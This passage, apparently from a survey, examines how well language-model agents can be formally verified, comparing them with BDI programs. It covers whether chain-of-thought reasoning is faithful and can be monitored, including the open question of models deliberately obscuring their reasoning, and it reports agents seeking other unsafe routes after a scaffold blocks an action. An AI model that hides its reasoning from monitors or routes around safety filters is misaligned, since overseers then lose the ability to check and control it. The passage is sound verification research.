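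On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate early on, before the text revealed an answer. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the methods improved more nearly together. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the classifier and the text-based judge gained accuracy, where zero means that they improved in step. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Stated reasoning therefore seems more informative when the model needs it to find the answer than when the answer is easy.

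The reasoning text can nevertheless strongly influence the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one grid decision with part of the reasoning from another, then forced the model to choose a move. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made with that prompt. The reasoning outweighed the correct state of the grid, which was still in the prompt.

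A second test added one sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model's preference switched to that move in every case where the eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. So the text comes closer to controlling the model's choice than the scaffold's records do. Unlike a guard, which has the same effect each time, a sentence has an effect that depends on how strongly the model already favours a move.

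A statement about the *state* may also have little to do with the decision. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its current situation at many points in its reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In a BDI agent, a change of plan starts with an event, such as the loss of `safe`. Here the grid stayed the same during the reasoning, so many of the changes may have come from working out a route, which the six answers would not show, rather than from revising a fact.

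Stated reasoning doesn't have to meet as strict a standard for monitoring as for proof. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that stated reasoning can help detect unsafe behaviour without exactly mirroring the computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored high on both. High coverage shows that the text contains a sufficient reason for the output, but the model may have produced the output for another reason.

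Emmons and colleagues say their measure complements tests with deliberately evasive models but does not replace them. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists as open questions whether models can obscure their reasoning on purpose and whether new architectures will do more of their reasoning without producing text.

### What probes read from activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from them. If a probe could detect whether the model represents `safe` as true, it might serve as the belief operator.

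*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes a method that resembles reading out a belief base. It trains a separate probe for each fact in a planning task to predict whether the fact will be true after the next action. But even very accurate probes would fall short of a belief base, because if 20 probes were each right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong in about 18% of states.

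Current probes are often much less accurate. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the grid, square by square, from activations before the reasoning began. At best, the probes identified 75.7% of squares correctly. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they located walls poorly. Overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

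In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, probes identified whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy before reasoning. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door. The prompt stated whether the agent had the key, so the perfect score for that fact may only show that the probe can recover what the text says. Accuracy for the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it.

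The choice of probe matters too. Boppana and colleagues found that simple linear probes performed close to chance on the final answers, while probes that combined activations from many positions in the text succeeded. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does report success with linear probes. The models processed sequences from a random process with hidden states, and the probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states better than control methods did. The researchers trained a new probe for each sequence, which is reasonable for testing whether the information is present, but a verifier would need one probe that works on untried inputs.

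Arghal and colleagues tested whether decoded beliefs explain behaviour by comparing each move with the best move on the reconstructed grid. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map. However, moves were generally optimal more often on the real grid than on the reconstructed one (84.1% against 77.3% on 11-by-11 grids, for example). If the reconstruction were the belief behind each move, it should predict moves better than the real grid does. The researchers suggest this may be because they used only the single most likely position for the agent and for the goal.

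Okcu and colleagues measure the mismatch directly. They estimate a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state from the probes, and a value *g* for each state from the model's past choices. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent does *a* in state *s*, the belief-action gap is

R = max over *a′* of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where *a* is the action taken and E is the average over *q*. The gap is zero if the agent took the best action given its estimated belief.

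For example, suppose a probe assigns the cruise controller a 90% belief that the distance is safe. Accelerating is worth 1 if the distance is safe and −20 if it is not, and braking is worth 0. The expected value of accelerating is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so accelerating gives a gap of 1.1 and braking gives a gap of 0.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer to 0.268 after reasoning. The moves became more consistent with the decoded belief even though that belief became vaguer. But *g* is uncertain, because after reasoning the fitted values predicted only 45.2% of moves in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from wrong fitted values rather than from the model disregarding its beliefs.

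The evidence for control is weaker still. Okcu and colleagues changed activations in a stretch of text where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choice only by editing all layers at once. The model may still use the information, because other edits might have worked. But a probe can detect a fact without identifying what determines the action, and AJPF's belief operator requires both.

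### Goals in a prompt

A BDI agent's goals are entries in its state, but a language model agent's goal is usually a sentence in its context. The sentence is easy to read, but the model may also pursue, or stop pursuing, goals that the sentence does not mention.

Arghal and colleagues tested this with a key that had no use. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, which the agent collected in 67.3% of runs. The written goal was therefore not the only influence on the agent's moves, and the researchers conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games.

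Researchers can instead infer a goal from behaviour, as Okcu and colleagues did with *g*, by identifying the preferences that best fit the observed choices. A verifier who then finds that the agent acts on these preferences learns little about why it acts, because the preferences were inferred from its actions.

### Intentions without a stack

AJPF can read a BDI agent's intention as soon as the agent commits to it. A language model's scaffold can store a written plan or a queue of tool calls, which is just as easy to read. But the model may depart from a written plan the next time it is called, unless the scaffold forces it to carry out the queued tool calls.

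Plans also leave some trace in the activations. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The activations therefore contain information about later steps, but far too little to identify an intention.

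Something like a commitment forms during reasoning. Okcu and colleagues define it as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move no longer changes. On average, the preference switched six times before that point, which came about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text also contained an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled before it, typically 523 tokens earlier (tokens are words or parts of words that a model processes).

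A language model's commitment to a preference can be identified only once its reasoning has finished, because until then the preference might switch again. A BDI program can also drop an intention, but until it does, the intention is a definite entry in the program's state.

### Planning claims against formal semantics

Developers often credit language model agents with planning, tracking their situation and correcting their own mistakes. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) test such claims by checking what the agents do, without trying to read their beliefs. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, a formal planning language, and made ten of them impossible. The models saw only a description in ordinary language. In one group of tasks, the system has to assign traffic to servers, and a server must have spare capacity before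 it can take more. A validator checked every action against the hidden PDDL model.

Such a precondition resembles a guard, except that the environment enforces it instead of the agent. In the offline tests, the model returned a complete plan or declared the task impossible. In the online tests, an agent acted step by step and could ask for the current state at any time, but one inapplicable action ended the attempt. The online tests could be easier but not harder, since an agent could fetch the description, write the same plan as the offline system and carry it out.

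The researchers ran four models with six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for 1,800 attempts in total:

| Model | Best offline result on solvable tasks | Best online result on solvable tasks | Impossible tasks recognised, in 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 |

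Agents asked for the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks. Adding a "critic", a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, made almost no difference to this. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not ask for the state.

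The results for impossible tasks bear on intentions, because a rational agent should drop a goal once it believes the goal is unachievable. The systems recognised impossibility in only 8.9% of attempts at these tasks. They falsely claimed that a solvable task was impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts. The cruise control agent also wouldn't detect an impossible goal by itself. It would stay suspended by Hold back, but it would never act against its guards to reach the speed limit.

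Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues attribute the online failures mainly to overconfidence, saying that the agents commit to actions based on beliefs they rarely check. This is plausible, but the action records fit other explanations too. An agent that assigns traffic to a full server may have lost track of the load, or it may have had the right figure in its context and chosen the action anyway. With a BDI agent, we could tell which happened by inspecting the belief base.

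The study is small, with one run of each configuration, and no difference between prompting methods or agent designs was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers chose older models that were not trained for long reasoning, so newer models may do much better. The method would still work for newer models, because validating actions does not require access to the model's beliefs.

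### Do the old words still fit?

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* makes a practical case for keeping the BDI vocabulary. It treats goals and constraints as desires, and structured plans or queued tool calls as intentions. This division suggests checking a plan before the scaffold adopts it, while the scaffold carries it out, and whenever new evidence might require a different one. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) offers a formal vocabulary for mental states that is also meant for systems with language models. Bădică and colleagues also find BDI useful for structuring such agents, but they consider it relatively clear that language models don't have beliefs or desires in the human sense.

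The same authors report a warning from within the research community that much of the recent literature borrows established agent terms without understanding the principles behind them. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" and "preference" throughout, but say the terms are only operational descriptions of what they measured.

Much of the disagreement comes from using words such as "belief" in several senses. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* distinguishes three senses of BDI: a philosophical sense, in which people explain actions by beliefs and plans; a logical sense; and an implementation sense, in which beliefs and intentions are data structures. If it helps to predict what a language model controller will do next, we can reasonably say in the philosophical sense that it braked because it believed the gap was too small, but AJPF's proofs need the implementation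 sense.

A label from the implementation sense misleads when it suggests a connection that the code does not contain. An engineer could give the new cruise controller a data structure called `beliefs`, update its `safe` entry correctly, and paste the whole structure into every prompt. A reader who knows Gwendolen would expect the car never to accelerate while `safe` is false. Gwendolen's guards ensure this, but in the new controller `beliefs` is only text in the model's prompt, and no code prevents the car from accelerating when `safe` is false.

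## Which guarantees survive if the language model may choose anything?

An engineer can supply the missing code by adding a check to the scaffold, so that it carries out "accelerate" only while its own record of `safe` is true. Verifying that rule doesn't require knowing what the language model believes. The verifier can treat the language model as a nondeterministic component, so that the model checker explores every output the language model could return at every call. Anything the checker proves this way holds for every language model.

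### The argument

Let *S* be the scaffold together with its verification environment, and let *O* be a set of outputs. Runs(*S*, *O*) is the set of runs that can occur if each call to the model may return any member of *O*. Runs(*S*, *m*) is the set of runs that can occur with a particular model *m*.

**Theorem.** Suppose *O* contains every output that *m* can produce. If a linear temporal formula φ holds on all runs in Runs(*S*, *O*), then φ holds on all runs in Runs(*S*, *m*).

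**Proof.** Take any run *r* in Runs(*S*, *m*). It starts in an initial state of *S*, as the runs in Runs(*S*, *O*) do. Each later step is either a step of the scaffold or the environment, which Runs(*S*, *O*) also allows, or a reply from *m*. Every reply from *m* is in *O*, so Runs(*S*, *O*) allows that step too. So *r* is in Runs(*S*, *O*), and φ holds on it.

The proof does not depend on the model's training, prompt or version, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the check. But they must check a BDI agent's program again after any change to its plan library.

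The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, because φ may fail on some run in Runs(*S*, *O*) and still hold with the real model. The theorem also doesn't cover claims that some run exists, such as "the car can reach the speed limit", because that run may need an output that *m* never gives.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for an architecture called Agentic Redux. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each acts on its own view of the accounts, together they overspend by $5,000. In Agentic Redux, the agents can only propose actions. A separate component sees the whole state and commits a proposal only if every declared rule, such as the budget limit, would still hold afterwards. It checks this with ordinary code, without calling a language model,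 so the rules hold even if a proposal results from a hallucination, a tool error or an attacker's instructions. However, if someone writes a rule incorrectly, the system enforces the incorrect rule.

### What the argument assumes

*O* has to be complete. A language model can return a misspelt command, an empty reply or a refusal, or it can never reply. No checker can try every possible text, so the verifier groups texts by what the scaffold does with them. For the cruise controller, the groups might be "accelerate", "brake", "maintain speed" and "unreadable". This works only if the scaffold treats all the texts in a group alike. If the code that reads the replies crashes on a very long one, the crash is a fifth outcome that a proof with four outcomes does not cover. A call that never returns is another outcome, which the scaffold has to handle with a time limit.

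The model must also have no way to act except through the scaffold. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files. Every tool call goes through one function that accepts only declared capabilities, so no undeclared request reaches external software, whatever the model outputs. The proof requires that the scaffold's code contain no path around this function, and Metere leaves checking this to inspection or a separate analysis.

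Metere also identifies effects that the function does not control. A permitted call may launch a script that does more than the call declared, so he analyses the scripts separately. The model can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message to the user, which involves no tool call.

Exhaustive search requires the third condition, a finite number of states, but the theorem does not. Sterling does without it by proving the result in the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of programming languages. A language model agent's context grows with every call, so a model checker that included it in the state would never reach the same state twice. The checker can leave the context out if no code in the scaffold reads it, because the context then affects a run only through the model's replies, and the checker already tries every reply. The scaffold's own counters, files and queues still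 need limits.

### Moving the unknown from the world to the decision

In the BDI checks with random percepts, only the world was unknown. With an unconstrained language model, the decision is unknown too, so any property the checker proves must follow from the scaffold's code alone.

Dennis and colleagues criticise a similar practice in the verification of hybrid automata, models that combine discrete states with equations of motion. Complicated decisions are hard to express in such a model, so modellers often replace them with a free choice among the possible outcomes. The model then includes states that the real decision-maker would have ruled out, and these can make a check fail even though the system is safe. They call these results "false negatives", though "false alarms" describes them better. They avoided the problem by checking the actual decision-making program.

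The false alarms return with a language model, and they are harder to dismiss. If a strange counterexample appears in the model of a BDI agent, the verifier can look for the guard that rules it out. But if a checker reports a run in which the language model outputs "accelerate" with a car five metres ahead, no line of code rules that out. Even if an engineer sent the same prompt a thousand times without getting that answer, this would show that the answer is rare but not that it is impossible.

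A free choice can still be useful if all the options are safe. The KeYmaera proof covers every choice that the rules allow the following car. The result therefore also holds for a scaffold that enforces those rules on any language model, as long as the assumptions about sensors, brakes and reaction time hold. But the rules always permit braking, so a car that stops and never moves again also satisfies them.

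### The cruise control agent in three designs

A language model can take over different parts of the cruise control agent's work. We can compare these arrangements by whether they preserve the safety property □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe) and the liveness property ◇**B** at_speed_limit.

The liveness property fails even for the BDI agent if the road never clears, so suppose that the road stays clear, the driver touches no pedal, and a car that repeatedly accelerates eventually reaches the limit. The seven plans then satisfy the property, because the agent keeps selecting Speed up until the car reaches the limit. Any liveness failure in the table is therefore due to the language model.

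| Design | What the model decides | Accelerates only if it believes `safe` | Eventually at the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded choice | Which applicable plan to use | Holds | Fails |
| Model as judge | Whether the distance is safe | Holds, but `safe` is the model's own report | Fails |
| Direct control | The command itself | Fails | Fails |

**Guarded choice.** The scaffold keeps the belief base and evaluates the guards. It then sends the model a list of the applicable plans, and the model chooses one. At most one of the original seven plans is applicable to any event, so the model would have nothing to decide. Suppose the programmer adds an eighth plan, Keep pace, for a smoother ride. It has the same trigger and guard as Speed up, but maintains the speed and then waits. If only one plan is applicable, the scaffold runs it without calling the model. The scaffold treats an unreadable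 reply as a choice of Keep pace.

The earlier hand check, in which `safe` was the only percept, had five states. Keep pace adds state 5, in which the agent believes `safe` and last maintained its speed. If `safe` is present, the model's choice determines whether the next state is 1 or 5, whatever the current state. If `safe` is absent, the agent brakes or holds back as before. The search takes 18 steps instead of 10. The last action is "accelerate" only in state 1, where the agent believes `safe`, so the safety property holds for any model.

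The same six states contain a counterexample to liveness. The agent starts in state 0 and enters state 5 when the model chooses Keep pace. If the model keeps choosing Keep pace, the agent stays in state 5 and the car never accelerates, although the road is clear.

The hand check assumes that the agent reads its percepts, chooses a plan and acts within one cycle, but a call to a language model takes time. A scaffold that evaluates the guard, waits for the reply and then accelerates has the same fault as the version of Speed up with its steps reversed. It can avoid the fault by evaluating the guard again after the reply arrives.

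The scaffold must also be able to brake while it waits for the language model. Otherwise the reaction time ε in the KeYmaera rules grows to the length of the model call. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, the required gap would rise from about 20 metres for a reaction time of half a second to 132 metres for three seconds.

When the model acts as a judge, it receives a camera image and reports whether the distance is safe. The scaffold stores the report as the belief `safe` and runs the original seven plans. The safety property holds without a new check because AJPF proved it with `safe` present or absent at random, and the model's report replaces that percept.

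The property now implies much less about the road. If the car in front is five metres away and the model reports that the distance is safe, the guard of Speed up passes and the car accelerates, as the proof permits. The BDI agent's belief came from a formula that engineers could read and sensors that they could test, but here the model's judgement links the belief to the road, and nobody can verify that judgement.

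Liveness fails as well. The model may report "not safe" every time on an empty road, so the agent holds back forever. It may also alternate between "safe" and "not safe", so the car repeatedly accelerates and brakes without ever reaching the limit.

Under direct control, the model outputs a command and the scaffold carries it out. Suppose the scaffold also keeps a correct record of `safe`, and the checker uses this record as the agent's belief. The safety property fails because the model may output "accelerate" at the first call, when `safe` is recorded as false. Liveness fails on the run in which the model always outputs "brake".

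A filter that rejects "accelerate" while the record is false restores the safety property, but it can't make the car brake, which the KeYmaera rules also require. With this filter alone, the model could output "maintain speed" until the car hits the one in front. To guarantee braking, the scaffold has to brake without waiting for the model. A requirement that something must happen within a fixed time is still a safety property, but it survives an unconstrained model only if the scaffold can meet it alone.

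The scaffold can sometimes restore liveness in the same way. In the guarded choice design, a programmer could add a rule that runs Speed up after the model has named Keep pace ten times in a row. Under the assumptions about the road and the car, the car then reaches the limit with any model, and the guard still preserves safety. This works because the programmer knows a step that always makes progress. For an agent that repairs software or answers customer complaints, nobody can write such a step in advance.

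In an experiment in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, a system blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions on a benchmark of customer service and similar transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This suggests that a model does not reliably turn to a safe alternative when the scaffold rejects its first choice. However, the result comes from a single study that nobody had replicated when the survey appeared. The system also missed some unsafe actions, whereas the filter in the cruise control case blocks every violation of the rule.

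### What liveness then needs

To prove that the car reaches the limit without the extra rule, the verifier has to write down an assumption about the model, much as Dennis and colleagues wrote down that planning succeeds. For guarded choice, one sufficient assumption is:

□(offered(Speed up) → ◇ chosen(Speed up))

In words, whenever the scaffold offers Speed up, the model eventually chooses it. The scaffold keeps offering Speed up until the car reaches the limit, and Keep pace never slows the car, so the car keeps gaining speed until it reaches the limit.

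When the model is the judge, the guarantee needs a stronger assumption. On a clear road, the model must at some point stop reporting "not safe", at least for long enough for the car to reach the speed limit. Assuming only that it reports "safe" again and again is too weak, because the run that alternates between the two reports also meets that assumption.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) organises such assumptions for whole workflows. Each step that calls a language model gets a contract, which lists the conditions that must hold before the step and those the step should establish. The tool checks whether the contracts fit together, explicitly assuming that the model fulfils each one. For the model as judge, the contract could require a recent camera image beforehand and specify that a report of "safe" must be true. The check would detect a workflow that calls the judge without a recent image, but it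 would not detect a wrong judgement. For conditions without a clear definition, the tool checks little more than that the variables exist, and it stores an explanation in ordinary language for a language model to check later.

Engineers can't settle an "eventually" assumption with finite tests, but they can test a probabilistic one, for example that the model chooses Speed up with probability at least *p* each time the scaffold offers it. The probability that the model doesn't choose it in *n* offers in a row is then at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.5, this bound is about 0.1% after ten offers, and it approaches zero as the offers continue.

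This calculation is valid only if *p* holds after any history. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a model that has just named Keep pace nine times may be less likely to name something else than one with an empty history. Tests that always begin with an empty history would miss this.

Recorded runs are better evidence, if someone can check them against the right rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for such checks, based on temporal logic, in which users write rules about the procedure an agent should follow. The share of recorded runs that obey a rule estimates how often the agent will obey it under similar conditions.

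### How small errors add up

The error rate per call matters when a safety property depends on the model, as the claim that the judge's reports are true does. If each call goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a cruise controller that calls the model once a second, *n* reaches 3,600 in an hour.

| Error rate per call | 20 calls | 200 calls | 3,600 calls |
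|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 30% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would therefore almost certainly make a mistake within an hour's drive. Some mistakes wouldn't cause a crash, such as a false report of "safe" on an empty road. If errors cluster, fewer hours of driving contain any errors, but the hours that do contain several.

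To keep the probability of an error below 1% per hour, the error rate must be below about 1 in 360,000 calls. If the true rate were 3/*n*, *n* independent tests would all pass only about 5% of the time, so after *n* such tests without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 360,000 would therefore take about 1.1 million tests without an error. The tests would also have to resemble real driving, and a new version of the model would require new ones.

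In the guarded choice design, the model's errors don't affect the safety property, however often they occur. This is a strong reason to let the scaffold evaluate as many conditions as it can.

### Probabilities instead of free choices

Probabilistic model checkers can handle several assumptions about the language model that fall between leaving it unconstrained and fixing its behavior. Their usual input is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are random with known probabilities and others are free choices. A strategy is a rule for making the free choices.

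*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses such a process to check plans that come from a language model. In its example, an agent has to visit several goals in order while an obstacle moves around. The agent must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8, avoid visiting them in the wrong order with a probability of at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way with a probability of at least 0.7. The checker calculates the probability for each given strategy and takes the least favourable one. The given strategies therefore correspond to *O* in the theorem, and the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside that set.

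Testing gives engineers only a range for a model's error rate. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how the Storm model checker handles this case with interval Markov decision processes, where a probability may lie anywhere between two limits. Suppose tests suggest that the model chooses Speed up between 60% and 90% of the time. In the worst case, the probability that it refuses five offers in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

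*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that runs the actual model during the check instead of assuming it may choose anything. The tool turns the current state into a prompt, queries the model for an action, works out which states can follow, and repeats this for each new state. Because the model's outputs determine every choice, only random events remain, and Storm can calculate the exact probability of, for example, running out of fuel. The false alarms disappear, since the tool explores only states that this model's choices can lead to.

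The result then holds for one model and one way of writing the prompt. It also requires the model to decide from the current state alone, as "memoryless" in the title indicates. For a cruise controller with four percepts, 16 prompts would be enough. If the prompt also contained the history of the drive, every history would be a new state, and the search would never end. If the model's answers vary from call to call, one answer per prompt doesn't show what the model will choose.

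### What current tools check

*Agentproof* (2026) comes close to the theorem. It reads agent programs written with four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and extracts a graph of the steps each agent can take. It then searches the graph for structural faults, such as dead ends, and for violations of temporal rules, such as a missing human review between two sensitive actions. A search that follows every branch covers every choice the model could make there. The temporal rules cover only safety properties, as the cruise control example suggests. In a test on 18 workflows, such faults were common, and the check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

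Verification in *Agentproof* is far faster than in AJPF, mainly because the extracted graph leaves out almost everything the agent reads and writes. *Agentproof* makes no claim about whether the model's outputs are true. Its result is also about the extracted graph, so an extraction mistake could invalidate it, as a mistake in the old translators from AgentSpeak could.

Metere's search covers sequences of tool calls. With up to 10 declared capabilities and one extra symbol for everything else, a session of 8 calls has at most 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences, which a computer can go through. But Metere also says the search should cover a typical length of about 100 calls, which allows about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences, too many to list. State matching, as in AJPF, avoids this growth. Sessions longer than the search covers depend on a check while the agent runs.

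Metere's combined theorem has another gap. It states that only declared capabilities ever appear in a session, but his definition counts requests the scaffold refused as appearances. An unconstrained model can therefore break the property by requesting an undeclared capability, even though the scaffold blocks the request. The narrower result, that no such request reaches outside software, is unaffected.

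*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes the setting of the theorem almost exactly. It treats the language model as a nondeterministic part of a state machine with about 120 states, and it provides 23 templates for properties such as human approval before every high-risk tool call. In the evaluation, however, AgentVerify checked recorded runs of a GPT-4 Turbo agent with 15 tools on 15 scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. A recording without violations does not rule out violations the next time the same agent runs.

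The analysis of recordings was 86.67% accurate. Simple checks on each action were 80% accurate, and Fang reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The variant that monitors agents while they run was only 6.67% accurate, because many violations were spread over more steps than its time limits allowed. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as at high risk of bias. An exhaustive check of the 120 states seems well within reach, and it would have no accuracy rate because it would produce a proof or a counterexample for each property.

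Other tools assign probabilities to the model's behaviour instead of searching all runs of a scaffold. *ProbGuard* (2025) represents an agent and its surroundings as a system that moves randomly between states, and uses this to predict safety problems while the agent runs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a random process and checks how likely the text is to have a given property. For the model as judge, a calculation of this kind could give the probability that it replies "safe" to a particular image, but would not show whether the distance in that image really is safe.

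## What can be checked when a language model is built into a BDI program?

In the guarded choice design for the cruise controller, the scaffold worked like a BDI interpreter that hands one step to a language model. Researchers have already built agents of this kind, which differ in the step they hand over. ChatBDI, from *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025), uses a language model to translate between people and agents. NatBDI, from *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024), uses one to judge whether a plan's guard holds. The *astra-langchain4j* library (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) lets a programmer call a language model from inside a plan. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use a language model to write new plans while they run.

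| What the language model does | What stays fixed | What a verifier no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Translates messages (ChatBDI) | The interpreter and the agent's own plans | Which messages arrive |
| Judges guards (NatBDI) | The interpreter and the plan bodies | Which plans are applicable |
| Answers calls inside plans (astra-langchain4j) | The interpreter and all the plans | Which value each call returns |
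| Writes plans | The interpreter, the original plans and the list of actions | Which plans the agent will have |

None of the four papers reports a verification of its system, and no one else seems to have published one. The systems use Jason, ASTRA, JaKtA (an AgentSpeak language embedded in Kotlin) and a purpose-built Python interpreter. AJPF supports none of these, so anyone using it to verify the agents would first have to rewrite them.

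### Translating between people and agents

Jason agents send each other messages with a sender, a receiver, a speech act and content. The speech act `tell` gives the receiver a belief, `achieve` gives it a goal, and `askOne` asks for one of its beliefs. ChatBDI adds an agent that translates between these messages and ordinary language. At the start, this agent adds plans to the other agents' plan libraries, without changing their source code, so that they can list their vocabulary, describe their plans and report messages they can't handle.

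When a person types a sentence, ChatBDI looks for the most similar fact in the receiving agent's vocabulary. If none is similar enough, it replies that it did not understand. Otherwise, a language model picks the speech act and adapts the fact to the sentence. A sentence about a 255-euro bid for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December should become a `tell` message with the content `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.

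Gatti and colleagues tested small models on a laptop, using sentences from ten domains. The system found the right fact for 82.9% of sentences and the right speech act for 63.6%. It got the exact content right in 25.2% of cases, and both the speech act and the content right in 17.5%. The best model for each task reached over 90% for speech acts and 45% for content. Some content errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary code could fix.

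A verifier could treat the translated messages like those sent to the satellite leader. The list of possible messages has to include every combination of a speech act and a fact in the vocabulary. It also has to include anything else the model might output, unless ordinary code rejects that output.

The proof may then guarantee less than it seems to. Suppose a passenger in the cruise-controlled car says the road looks safe, and ChatBDI turns this into a `tell` message containing `safe`. The agent now believes `safe` and may accelerate, so the requirement □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe) still holds, although the belief did not come from the distance calculation. Jason records the source of each belief, so the programmer can write guards that accept `safe` only from the sensors, but the property must then specify the source too.

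The check must also include the plans that ChatBDI adds. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that adding plans at run time may raise security concerns in sensitive domains. They also want to let users teach agents new plans in ordinary language, and a proof about the original plan library wouldn't cover those new plans.

### Judging whether a guard holds

NatBDI agents hold their beliefs as English sentences and use plans that people write in a restricted form of English. For example, the plan for getting a metal pot applies if the agent is in the kitchen and sees that the cupboard is closed. Its steps are to open the cupboard and take the pot.

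To test a guard, NatBDI uses a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Let *B* be the set of beliefs and *C* the set of conditions in the guard. The guard holds if

for every *c* in *C*, there is some *b* in *B* such that the model classifies *c* as following from *b*.

A single wrong "yes" is enough to satisfy a condition, so the risk of accepting a false condition grows with the number of beliefs. If the model wrongly says "yes" for 1% of pairs, independently of each other, a false condition passes about 10% of the time with ten beliefs. The model also considers only one belief at a time, so it can miss conditions that follow only from two beliefs together. For example, "the distance is safe" might follow from "the car in front is 30 metres away" and "20 metres is enough", but from neither alone.

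If no plan applies, or a plan fails, the agent uses a fallback policy that Ichida and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In tasks that involved melting a substance, the average score rose from 0.03 with no written plans to 0.67 with 13. In an easier task, finding a non-living object, it rose from 0.66 to 0.98 with 30 plans. With the same 13 plans but smaller classifiers, the melting score fell to 0.33 and 0.23. The behaviour of such a program therefore depends heavily on the classifier, which isn't in the program text.

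One way to verify a NatBDI agent is to let each guard pass or fail at random. For the cruise controller, the safety property then fails, because Speed up may run when the agent doesn't believe `safe`. Properties that depend only on the order of steps in a plan still hold. For example, an agent following the plan for the metal pot never tries to take the pot before opening the cupboard. But the fallback policy can choose other actions, so this doesn't establish how the agent as a whole behaves.

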